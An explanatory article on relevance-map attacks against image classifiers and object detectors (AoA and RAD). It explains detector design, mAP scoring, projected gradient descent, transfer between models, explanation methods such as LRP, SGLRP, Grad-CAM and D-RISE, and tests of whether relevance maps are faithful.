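# Relevance attacks on object detectors and what they show about detection reliability

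## Object detectors, adversarial images and relevance maps

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each drawn around one object and labelled with a class ("car", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, mobile robots and surveillance systems use detectors to find people, vehicles and obstacles. Researchers have known since at least 2017 that small computed changes to an image, usually too faint for people to notice, can make a detector miss objects or mislabel them. A relevance attack is one way to compute such a change. It uses a relevance map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the detector's output, and alters the image until the regions that contributed most lose their influence. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for detectors, called it RAD, and reported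 that a change computed on one detector also impaired eight others. How far this finding casts doubt on detectors in general depends on how they work and how researchers score them.

### From pixels to boxes

The first part of an object detector, the backbone, turns an image's pixels into features, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing its part of the image. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, describe a typical grid as having one thirty-second of the image's height and width, with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high therefore becomes a grid of 20 by 15 cells. Detectors with quite different designs often share a backbone, so an attack that disrupts the backbone's features may disrupt all the detectors that share it.

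The detector next proposes candidate boxes, places where an object might be. It proposes far more boxes than there are objects. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) counted around 300 per image in the detector they attacked. For each candidate, the detector computes a score for every class, plus one for "background", and adjusts the box's edges. Several candidates usually land on the same car, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. The detector also discards boxes with low confidence. The final list might be "car, 0.92; stop sign, 0.88".

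A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions, then classifies them. A one-stage detector such as YOLOv3 predicts boxes and classes together, starting from preset reference boxes (anchors) or from a grid of possible object centres.

Transformer detectors, which began with Carion and colleagues' DETR, have a fixed number of slots. An encoder mixes information between the cells of the feature grid, and a decoder then assigns each slot either one object or "no object". The review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reports 100 slots for COCO, the standard benchmark of photographs with 80 object categories. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, so most slots stay empty. Training matches each real object to exactly one slot and penalises duplicates, so DETR does not need non-maximum suppression.

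### Scoring a detector

A predicted box almost never matches the true one pixel for pixel, so evaluation needs a rule for what is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one sits 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, which gives an IoU of one third. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) counts a detection as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. The shifted box fails at that threshold, although a person might well say it had found the object. It would pass if the shift were less than about 33 pixels.

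Researchers use these verdicts to compute mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class in a single number, and mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. An attack is stronger if it leaves the detector with a lower mAP.

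Two versions of the score are common. One uses a single IoU threshold and is called mAP50 when that threshold is 0.50. The other, the main COCO score, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the COCO score for its attack. The choice makes a large difference. For YOLOv3 on unaltered COCO images, Chen and colleagues report 56.4 at the 0.50 threshold, 35.8 at 0.75 and 33.4 for the COCO average.

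The average also drops when boxes are slightly displaced. A detector might find and name every object but place each 100-pixel-wide box 20 pixels too far to the right. Each box would then have an IoU of about 0.67 and pass four of the ten thresholds, so the detector would score 100 on mAP50 but 40 on the COCO average. An attack that halves the averaged mAP may therefore have shifted boxes rather than hidden half of the objects, which matters for a car that has to brake for a pedestrian.

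### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a model fail. To keep the change faint, researchers set a perturbation bound, ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in ordinary image files, but many programs rescale them to between 0 and 1, and papers differ in which scale they quote. A bound of 16 on the first scale is about 0.063 on the second, and a bound of 8 is about 0.031.

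Xie and colleagues showed that random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has very little effect. Their perturbation cut one Faster R-CNN model's mAP from 69.1 to 5.9, but the model still scored 68.7 when they randomly shuffled the perturbation before adding it to the images. The damage therefore comes from the arrangement of the changes, which the attacker has to compute.

The standard way to compute it is projected gradient descent. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that falls as the detector gets worse. Xie and colleagues, whose own update rule is a relative of this method, took the score of the correct class minus the score of a chosen wrong class and summed it over the candidate boxes. Four steps follow:

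1. Add random noise within the bound to the original image.
2. Run the detector on the result and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, that is, whether raising this pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss. The detector's own weights stay fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original or outside the valid pixel range (this is the "projection"), and return to step 2.

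In symbols, with x for the image, k for the number of the round, L for the loss and α for the step size:

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) − α · sign(∂L/∂x(k)) )

Jayasundara and colleagues run ten rounds with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Ten steps of 2 could shift a pixel by 20, so clipping is needed to keep the shift within 8.

Projected gradient descent gets most of its strength from repetition. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) compared it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step. A step of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale lowered DETR's mAP from 42.0 to 29.3. Ten rounds of projected gradient descent lowered it to 9.5, even within a tighter bound of about 0.039.

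### Attacks with and without access to the model

Computing that gradient requires the detector's weights. An attack that uses the weights of its target model is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker does not have the weights and has two options. One is to send the model many test images and learn from its outputs, but Chen and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that takes more than 30,000 queries, which the model's owner would easily notice. The other is to compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the victim. If it does, the perturbation transfers. Transfer is the more worrying case for the safety of a deployed detector, because keeping the weights secret does not protect against it.

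Nazeri and colleagues measured transfer as a rate, the mAP points that the victim loses divided by the points that the surrogate loses. Perturbations computed on DETR by projected gradient descent had a rate of 106% on a DETR with a deeper backbone and 55% on Faster R-CNN. The single-step attack had a higher rate on Faster R-CNN, 67%, but did less damage. Converted back into points, the loss was between 8 and 9, compared with about 18 for projected gradient descent. A transfer rate can be high simply because the attack was weak on the surrogate too.

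Perturbations transfer much better between similar models. Xie and colleagues found the strongest transfer between networks of the same architecture. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations also transfer between models whose backbones are of the same type but differ in depth, and attributes much of the effect to the backbone. DETR and the Faster R-CNN in Nazeri and colleagues' test both had a ResNet-50 backbone, so even their 55% is not a clean measure of transfer between dissimilar models.

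Most work on transfer concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. The survey *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks on classifiers. Detectors looked harder to attack this way for two reasons. First, they have many more outputs. A classifier for 80 categories produces 80 scores, while DETR's 100 slots, each with four box coordinates and a score for every class, produce more than 8,000 numbers. Second, the candidate boxes in a two-stage detector change when the image is perturbed. Xie and colleagues point out that an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, and that the detector may still classify the new candidates correctly. They therefore attacked around 3,000 densely packed candidates instead of 300, so that almost any new box would lie close to one they had already attacked.

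The other reason is that two classifiers differ mainly in their backbones, while two detectors may also differ in how they propose boxes, score them and remove duplicates. A perturbation that exploits the proposal step of Faster R-CNN can't do the same in YOLOv3, which has no separate proposal step.

Citing three papers from 2017 to 2019, Chen and colleagues write that most imperceptible attacks had reduced black-box detectors' mAP by only 5 to 10%, or 2 to 4 points for a detector that starts at 40, even where surrogate and victim differed only in the backbone. The figure is best read as describing those particular attacks, since Faster R-CNN lost 18 points in Nazeri and colleagues' test to plain projected gradient descent with no special provision for transfer. Chen and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had designed an attack on detectors specifically for transfer, but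 this leaves out UEA, a 2018 attack that Yahn and colleagues list alongside RAD as surrogate-based. Such disagreements are hard to settle from published numbers alone, because papers vary the bound, the surrogate and the version of mAP all at once. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) blame the lack of standardised evaluation for the slow progress of defences, which lag behind those for classifiers.

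### Relevance maps and the idea of attacking them

A relevance map has the same height and width as the image, and its value at each pixel estimates how much that pixel contributed to one chosen output of the model, such as the "stop sign" score of one box. Explanation methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), its variant SGLRP and Grad-CAM produce the map after the model has run. Researchers developed these methods so that people could check what a prediction is based on. Chen and colleagues observed that detectors of different designs produce similar maps for the same photograph of a stop sign, with the high values on the sign. They think this happens because the maps depend mostly on the image and little on the model. If so, a perturbation that disrupts the map on a surrogate should also disrupt it on the victim. RAD therefore uses the relevance map as its loss, whereas earlier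 attacks used the detector's scores. However, two models with similar maps on clean images may still respond differently to a perturbed image, and only tests on victims can show whether they do.

### Three things called "attention"

The literature on these attacks uses the word "attention" for three different objects, and confusing them makes the results unintelligible.

Some authors use "attention" to mean relevance maps. Chen and Huang, two of RAD's authors, had earlier attacked the relevance maps of image classifiers in a paper whose title calls them "attention". A relevance map is an estimate made from outside the detector. The detector doesn't need the map to run, and two explanation methods can give different maps for the same prediction.

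Encoder attention, by contrast, is part of the model. In DETR's encoder, each cell of the feature grid has a weight for every cell, including itself, that sets how much that cell contributes to its updated features. The street photograph has a 20 by 15 grid, so each cell has 300 weights, which add up to 1. Each encoder layer computes several such sets in parallel. Altering these weights directly alters the detections. However, they cannot replace a relevance map, because a large weight in one layer does not show how much a pixel contributed to the final box, which also depends on all the later layers.

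The third object is a map that the attacker uses. AFOG, the attack by Yahn and colleagues, multiplies the perturbation pixel by pixel with what they call an attention map. The map starts with the value 1 everywhere, and the attack adjusts it each round so that the perturbation grows where it does the most harm and shrinks elsewhere. "Weighting map" is a safer name, close to the one Jayasundara and colleagues use, because AFOG's main targets are detection transformers. These have their own encoder attention, and a reader could easily think the attack is aimed at that. AFOG's loss contains only box and class terms. Encoder attention does collapse when AFOG succeeds, but Jayasundara and colleagues describe the collapse as a by-product.

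## How relevance maps are computed for detectors

RAD computes its relevance maps with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method designed for image classifiers. LRP divides the score of one class among the pixels. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) require the pixels' shares to add up approximately to that score. A positive share counts as evidence for the class and a negative share as evidence against it. Many different divisions would meet this condition, so the relevance map depends on the rule for dividing the score.

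### The positive-weight rule

A network consists of layers of nodes, each of which holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the activations in the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and, in most image models, replaces a negative total with zero. LRP works backward from the class score at the output, passing each node's relevance down to the nodes that fed it in proportion to what each contributed.

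Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, count only contributions through positive weights, and Chen and colleagues took over this rule for RAD. With a for activation, R for relevance, and w⁺ for a weight if it is positive and zero if it is not, lower node n receives

R(n) = Σₘ [ a(n) · w⁺(n,m) / Σₖ a(k) · w⁺(k,m) ] · R(m)

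The sum over m covers the nodes in the upper layer, and the sum over k covers all the nodes that feed m.

Suppose two lower nodes have activations 2 and 1 and feed two upper nodes. The first upper node has relevance 0.6 and receives its inputs through weights 0.5 and 1. The lower nodes contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1, so each gets half of the relevance, 0.3. The second upper node has relevance 0.2 and weights 1 and −1. The rule ignores the negative weight, so the first lower node gets the whole 0.2. The lower nodes end up with 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, the same total as the upper nodes. This is the conservation property of LRP, and because it holds at every layer, the total relevance at the pixels equals the total at the output.

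Conservation does not guarantee a good map, because rules that produce different maps can all satisfy it. Binder and colleagues also describe the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions and is named after a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under that rule, the second upper node, which received 2 and −1 for a total of 1, passes down 0.4 and −0.2. The lower nodes then have 0.7 and 0.1. The total is still 0.8, but the second lower node has a third of the relevance it had before.

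Binder and colleagues compared five settings of these rules on 5,000 images from each of two photograph collections, ImageNet and MIT Places. They overwrote pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the class score fell. On both collections, the epsilon rule with its constant set to 1 did best and the positive-weight rule did worst. RAD builds on the positive-weight rule, but adds a correction for competing classes that the test did not include.

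The positive-weight rule assumes that activations are never negative. Pixel values can be negative because many programs first subtract an average colour from the image, so the lowest layer has a separate rule that uses the range of possible pixel values. Each pixel's contribution is the size of its weight multiplied by a distance, which is measured up from the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and down from the highest if it is negative. For example, if pixels run from −1 to 1, a pixel of −0.5 is 0.5 above the lowest value, so with a weight of 2 it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. The shares again add up to the relevance above them.

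### Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Plain LRP starts with the score of the target class and sets every other class to zero. Its maps often barely change when the target class changes. *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector* (Tsunakawa, Kameya et al., 2019) computed LRP maps for a dog that a detector had correctly classified, first with "dog" as the target and then with "cat", and the two maps were almost the same. Fur, legs and outlines support both classes, and LRP has no step that removes this shared evidence.

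Softmax gradient LRP (SGLRP), the method of Iwana and colleagues, changes only the starting values. Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. SGLRP starts each class with the gradient of the target's probability with respect to that class's raw score. A target with probability p starts with p(1 − p), and a rival class with probability q starts with −pq.

With three classes at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first as the target, the values are:

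- first class: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- second class: −0.7 × 0.2 = −0.14
- third class: −0.7 × 0.1 = −0.07

The starting relevance values add up to zero. SGLRP passes them down by the same rules as LRP, then sets every negative pixel to zero. A region that supports the first and second classes equally gains relevance from one and loses it to the other, so it fades from the map. An earlier method, contrastive LRP, gave every rival class the same penalty. SGLRP penalises the second class twice as heavily as the third because the classifier gives it twice the probability. This weighting helps when there are many classes, most of them unrelated to the picture.

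Iwana and colleagues tested the correction on 50,000 ImageNet images with the classifier VGG16. They covered a small patch around the highest point of each map and measured how far the target class's probability fell. When the target was the correct class, patches placed using SGLRP lowered the probability more than those placed using LRP or contrastive LRP at all five patch sizes, from 1 to 9 pixels wide. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level method, did slightly better than SGLRP when patches were at least 5 pixels wide. When the target was the second most probable class, often another object in the picture, SGLRP did best at every size. Covering the highest point of the LRP map raised that class's probability, presumably because the point lay on the main object.

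The correction also changes what the map means, because an SGLRP map shows why the model scored one class above its likely rivals, not everything the model used. In a photograph of a spider's web, SGLRP removed the spider almost entirely from the map for "spider web". The classifier may well have used the spider to recognize the web, but the spider is stronger evidence for "spider", so the subtraction removes it. Iwana and colleagues also found poor maps where the target filled the whole image or was a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert.

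The strength of an SGLRP map does not measure confidence either. The target's starting relevance is 0.21 at a probability of 0.7 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the raw map becomes fainter as confidence rises. Chen and colleagues normalise their maps, which makes regions within one map comparable but makes the overall brightness meaningless.

### One map for each box and each output

A detector outputs class scores and coordinates for every box. Detectors in the YOLO family also output an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. These outputs can depend on different parts of the image. For example, a windscreen may be enough to classify something as a car, while the position of the box's lower edge depends on the tyres. Each relevance map must therefore be computed for a specific output of a specific box.

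Explanation methods for classifiers do not fully explain detections by themselves. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) applies two of them, LIME and RISE, to detectors and notes that they explain the class but not the location. In *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad still describe research on explaining detectors as scarce. RAD needs a single map that covers several boxes, so Chen and colleagues extended SGLRP to many outputs.

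Tsunakawa and colleagues had adapted LRP to a detector the year before RAD. Their method, contrastive relevance propagation, works on SSD, a one-stage detector that makes its predictions from six layers of different resolution. To explain the class of a box, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give the chosen class output of that box a relevance of 1.
2. Pass it down one layer by the positive-weight rule, and do the same separately for every other class.
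3. At each node of that layer, subtract the average relevance for the other classes from the relevance for the chosen class.
4. Pass the differences, positive and negative, down to the pixels.

The average in step 3 gives "sheep" and "aeroplane" equal weight when contrasting them with "dog", whereas SGLRP would weight them by probability. Step 3 still removes much of what "dog" and "cat" have in common, so their maps no longer look alike.

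The box's position needs a different rule. SSD starts from a preset box and predicts four offsets, which move its centre horizontally and vertically and change its width and height. Contributions that push an offset down can make it negative, so Tsunakawa and colleagues use positive weights in the first step for a positive offset and negative weights for a negative one. They then subtract the average relevance for the classes, which leaves the regions that matter particularly to the box's position.

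They used the maps to examine mistakes, including a dog that SSD had called a sheep and a box it had wrongly shifted to the left and widened. For the dog, they could compare a map for "sheep" with one for "dog". For the box, they drew a separate map for each offset. These case studies show that the method can produce different maps for different outputs, but they do not measure how accurate the maps are.

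### Grad-CAM on YOLO

Grad-CAM computes relevance at a late layer of the network rather than at the pixels. Each cell of that layer's coarse grid holds a list of features, and each feature's values across the grid form a small map. For each feature, Grad-CAM computes the gradient, which is how much the chosen output would rise if the feature grew, and averages it over the grid to get the feature's weight. The relevance map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, enlarged to the size of the image. It is coarse because one cell can cover hundreds of pixels.

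In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) applied Grad-CAM to a small version of YOLOv3 trained to find people, cycles, cars, trucks and trains. The detector's final list contains the boxes left after non-maximum suppression, so the researchers first traced each box back to the numbers that had produced it. They then computed one map for objectness and one for the class.

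For a correctly detected person in a street scene, the objectness map was bright wherever the detector found a possible object, while the class map was bright mostly on people, including people other than the one in the box. Yamauchi (2024) explains in *Spatial Sensitive Grad CAM* that this happens because Grad-CAM measures which features matter but not where in the image they matter, so its maps explain a class rather than a particular object. Multiplying the features by a second map, which estimates the importance of each position, makes the explanation specific to one box. Yamauchi notes that the corrected map may cover only part of the region that matters.

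Kirchknopf and colleagues also show that a map's colours can easily mislead. Their detector mistook a red poster with a white block of text for a truck. When they stretched the map's values to fill the whole colour scale, as is usual, the poster showed up as strongly as if the detector had been certain. On a scale shared by all images in the dataset, the same map was much weaker, in line with the detector's low confidence.

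### Covering parts of the image

Masking methods cover parts of the image, run the detector again and record how its output changes, so they don't need access to the model's internals. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced random masking for classifiers, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to detectors as D-RISE.

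D-RISE divides the image into a coarse grid and randomly covers about half of the cells. After each run it looks for the box that most resembles the original detection. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, give the measure of resemblance as a product of three numbers:

similarity = IoU × objectness × agreement of the class scores

The last factor, class agreement, is 1 if the two boxes have class scores in the same proportions. If a mask leaves most of a car visible, the best box might have an IoU of 0.8 with the original, an objectness of 0.9 and a class agreement of 0.95, for a similarity of 0.68. If another mask covers the windscreen and wheels, the values might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, for a similarity of 0.18. D-RISE adds up all the masks, each weighted by its similarity, so pixels that were visible when the detection survived get high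 values.

Because the similarity measure includes IoU, the map reflects the position of the box as well as its class. It does not separate the two, so a low similarity may mean that the detector missed the object or that the predicted box moved.

Masking methods run the detector many times for each explanation. D-RISE uses 5,000 masks by default, with one run per mask. Truong and colleagues divide the image into its visible segments instead of a grid and use 4,000 masks. They found that D-RISE's maps become noisy unless the grid suits the size and shape of the object. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of runs for a related masking method by testing parts of all the boxes at once. For an image with ten objects, YOLO needed 271 runs instead of 2,071.

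Their examples also raise a difficulty for anyone attacking a map. The detector could recognise an apple from either its top or its upper curve, and a person from a foot. When several regions are each sufficient, a map that marks one of them is correct, but removing that region may not remove the detection.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) argue in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* that existing methods can miss features that matter only in combination, because they score pixels one at a time. Their method uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory, to score each region by the average change it makes when added to groups of other regions. It also includes terms for the joint effect of regions.

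### Which maps suit an attacker

D-RISE is the natural choice for checking a commercial detector when only its inputs and outputs are available. In a transfer attack, the attacker has the surrogate's weights, so D-RISE's ability to work without them is no advantage. The attacker needs a map whose gradient with respect to the pixels takes little computation, because every round of the attack uses this gradient.

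| Method | Access to the model | Work for one map | Gradient of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP and SGLRP | weights and activations | one run forward, one pass back | available through the propagation rules |
| Contrastive relevance propagation | weights and activations | the same, plus a step for each class | possible in principle by the same route |
| Grad-CAM | one feature layer and its gradients | one run forward, a partial pass back; about half a second in Kirchknopf and colleagues' test | possible, but requires the gradient of a gradient |
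| D-RISE | inputs and outputs only | thousands of runs | only with the weights, through every masked run |

LRP does not use gradients, as Binder and colleagues point out. But its rules consist of sums, products and divisions of activations and weights, so automatic differentiation can compute how the resulting map depends on each pixel. Chen and colleagues obtained their attack gradient this way. They chose SGLRP over other methods for classifiers because it is good at excluding irrelevant regions.

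Attacking D-RISE would take far more computation. A ten-round attack with 5,000 masks per round would need 50,000 forward passes and 50,000 backward passes for a single photograph. The masks do not prevent the attack, since they stay fixed while the pixels change.

LRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, and a new design may contain layers for which nobody has written one. Binder and colleagues extended LRP to a common normalisation layer that the original rules could not handle, and their choice of rule for that one layer changed how well the maps performed. D-RISE needs no such rules and works the same way on convolutional detectors and transformers.

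### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map is faithful if the regions it marks are the ones the model relies on. People tend to judge maps by whether the bright area lies on the object, but this does not show whether the model relies on that area. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) concludes from earlier work that visual inspection is not enough.

Truong and colleagues' results show that relevance maps can become much more concentrated on the object while describing the detector hardly any better. They measured what share of a map's total value fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object, and scored the map's faithfulness by how well it predicted the effect of removing and restoring pixels. When they added two refinements to the basic version of their method, the share inside the box rose from 12% to 35%, but the faithfulness score rose only from 87.3 to 88.1.

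A tidy map can still be wrong. Kelly and colleagues assume that a good explanation lies inside the detected box and count bright pixels outside it as a fault. But detectors also use the surroundings. In one of Truong and colleagues' examples, a detector reported a bench mainly because of the ground around some wooden planks. Kelly and colleagues' standard would penalize a map that correctly showed this.

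Deletion is the usual test of faithfulness. The tester removes pixels, most relevant first, runs the model after each step and plots the score against the share of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so a large area is better. For detectors, the score usually combines confidence with the IoU between the new box and the original.

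*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) used the deletion test to compare D-RISE with EigenCAM, which finds the dominant pattern in one layer's activations regardless of the class or the box. The test used YOLOv8s, a widely used one-stage detector, and 300 pedestrians from each of two collections of driving video, PIE and JAAD. The average area under the deletion curve was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM. But D-RISE needed far more computing time, because it took 10,000 runs per pedestrian (2,000 masks, repeated five times), while EigenCAM took one.

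The same data show that the test is flawed, because the area under the curve depends on the detection's starting score as well as on the map. A weak detection has a low score before anyone removes a pixel, so its area is small whatever the map looks like. If one detection starts at 0.8 and another at 0.4, and both lose the same fraction at each step, the second has half the area. In PIE, the average area for D-RISE was 0.083 for the pedestrians that YOLOv8s had detected with the least confidence and 0.200 for those it had detected with the most, but this doesn't show that the maps were better for the weak detections. Florez-Zela found correlations of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD between the area and the starting score. The flaw doesn't affect the comparison of D-RISE with EigenCAM, because both methods explained the same detections.

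Attacks cause this problem because a successful perturbation lowers the detector's scores. A deletion test on the attacked image will therefore tend to give a smaller area, even if the explanation has not improved. Anyone who compares maps before and after an attack first has to match detections with similar scores.

Florez-Zela did this for the two collections and found that, among detections with starting scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the areas for D-RISE were still 0.03 to 0.05 larger in PIE than in JAAD. The detector and the method were the same, so a result from one collection may not hold for another. RAD uses SGLRP rather than D-RISE or EigenCAM, so these figures do not show how well SGLRP works on detectors.

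Deletion can also mislead because an image with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the model's training data. The score may fall due to the patches rather than the missing evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the choices that affect the outcome, such as the size of the pieces removed and what replaces them. One alternative is to remove the supposedly important pixels from the training images, retrain the model and measure how much worse it becomes. Hooker and colleagues did this for classifiers and found that several explanation methods scored about as well as random rankings.

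In the test with randomised weights, the tester replaces some or all of the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. A map that describes what the model learned should change. Adebayo and colleagues found methods whose maps hardly changed, which means that they mainly reproduced features of the image, such as edges. Truong and colleagues altered the weights of the detector YOLOX and report that their map moved to another region. They illustrate this with a single image, and their method could hardly fail the test because it relies entirely on the detector's outputs.

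For RAD, this test matters more than deletion, because Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's transfer between detectors to relevance maps that hardly depend on the model. Well-trained detectors may have learned to use the same evidence, in which case similar maps reflect a real common weakness. Or the explanation method may draw similar maps for any model, trained or not, in which case the similarity is weak evidence of a shared weakness. The resemblance between LRP's maps for "dog" and "cat" is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although SGLRP's subtraction was designed to reduce that resemblance. If maps from three trained detectors agree on a stop sign, either explanation could be right, and comparing them with maps from a detector with randomised weights would help to show which one is.

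Chen and colleagues cite one attack that changes a classifier's relevance map but not its prediction, and another that changes the prediction but not the map. A distorted map can therefore occur without a wrong prediction, and vice versa.

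## The earlier attack on image classifiers (2020)

RAD grew out of Attack on Attention (AoA), an attack on classifiers' relevance maps that Sizhe Chen, Xiaolin Huang and three colleagues published in 2020. Chen's bachelor's thesis at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability* (2020), covers AoA and then an early version of RAD.

Chen started from the observation that three classifiers of different design, VGG19, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, have similar relevance maps for the same photograph. He suggested that networks trained to imitate human judgement may rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, so damage to one classifier's map would carry over to the others. Earlier researchers had noticed that successful attacks change the map, but they took this only as a sign of success, whereas AoA includes the map in the loss.

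### Four ways to attack a map

AoA computes its maps with SGLRP. Write h(x, y) for the map of image x and class y, and ‖h‖ for the sum of its absolute values over all pixels. Let c be the correct class, r the class with the second-highest probability, and x₀ the original image. Chen tried four losses, each of which the attacker tries to lower:

- suppress: ‖h(x, c)‖
- distract: −‖ h(x, c)/max h(x, c) − h(x₀, c)/max h(x₀, c) ‖
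- boundary: ‖h(x, c)‖ − ‖h(x, r)‖
- logarithmic boundary: log ‖h(x, c)‖ − log ‖h(x, r)‖

The suppress loss weakens the correct class's map everywhere. The distract loss divides each map by its own highest value, so only the pattern matters. This loss falls as the bright areas move from their original positions. The boundary loss compares the correct class's map with that of the closest competing class, an idea Chen took from the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which makes the same comparison using the classifier's raw scores.

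The logarithmic version compares the same two maps by their ratio. Chen tried the ratio because map values vary a lot between models. If the map for "salamander" adds up to 6 and the runner-up's map to 2, the boundary loss is 4 and the logarithmic loss is log 3, about 1.1. In a model whose map values are ten times larger, the boundary loss would be 40, but the logarithmic loss would still be about 1.1.

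Scale alone can't explain why the ratio might work better, though, because AoA divides the gradient by its average size before each step. Multiplying the whole loss by ten would leave the step unchanged. The logarithm does change the balance between the two maps. If the correct class's map totals 6 and the rival's totals 2, the logarithm gives three times as much weight to strengthening the rival's map as to weakening the correct one, while the boundary loss weights them equally.

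The final AoA loss adds cross-entropy, the usual loss for both training and attacking classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability:

L_AoA(x) = L_log(x) − λ · L_ce(x), with λ = 1,000

Because the attacker minimizes the total loss, the minus sign raises cross-entropy and lowers the correct class's probability. The rest of the attack is projected gradient descent, using the scaled gradient instead of the gradient's sign. Replacing L_AoA with −L_ce turns it back into an attack on the prediction. L_AoA requires computing two relevance maps and differentiating through them in every round.

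### Transfer from one surrogate

Chen compared the losses on 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, leaving out those that the victim already misclassified. The baselines were CW and projected gradient descent on cross-entropy (PGD). No pixel value could change by more than 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, about three times the limit of 8 that Jayasundara and colleagues use on detectors. Chen changed pixels by an average of 2 per round and stopped when the root mean square change exceeded 7, which took about ten rounds.

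With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the victims misclassified the following percentages of the altered images. The last column is the mean over these three victims and three others (VGG19, InceptionV3 and InceptionResNetV2).

| Loss | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | NASNetLarge | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 67.8 | 46.8 | 28.4 | 45 |
| Raw scores (CW) | 66.6 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 46 |
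| Suppress | 66.8 | 54.8 | 33.0 | 50 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 49 |
| Boundary | 50.2 | 44.0 | 21.7 | 39 |
| Logarithmic boundary | 74.9 | 59.2 | 36.3 | 55 |
| AoA (logarithmic boundary and cross-entropy) | 78.7 | 63.9 | 41.0 | 58 |

Every loss fooled ResNet50 nearly 100% of the time, so the losses differed only in how well their attacks transferred to other models. Chen chose the combined loss, which did best on all six victim models. Most of its 13-point advantage over PGD came from the map term, since the logarithmic boundary loss beat PGD by 10 points without any cross-entropy.

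### Whether the shared map causes the transfer

Similar maps on clean photographs do not prove that changing the maps causes the other classifiers to fail. In Chen's pinwheel example, an attack on VGG19 also disturbed the other models' maps, and all the models misclassified the picture. But SGLRP computes its map from the class probabilities, so almost anything that changes the prediction will also change the map. The example fits the hypothesis, though it would look much the same if the changed maps were only a side effect.

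The comparison between losses is better evidence. CW is nearly a control for the logarithmic boundary loss, because the difference between two raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Both attacks therefore use a ratio to compare the correct class with its nearest rival, but CW computes it from outputs and the logarithmic boundary loss computes it from maps. The map-based attack did better by 9 points on average. The match isn't exact, because CW's loss has a cut-off beyond which widening the margin on the surrogate no longer improves the loss, and this can limit transfer.

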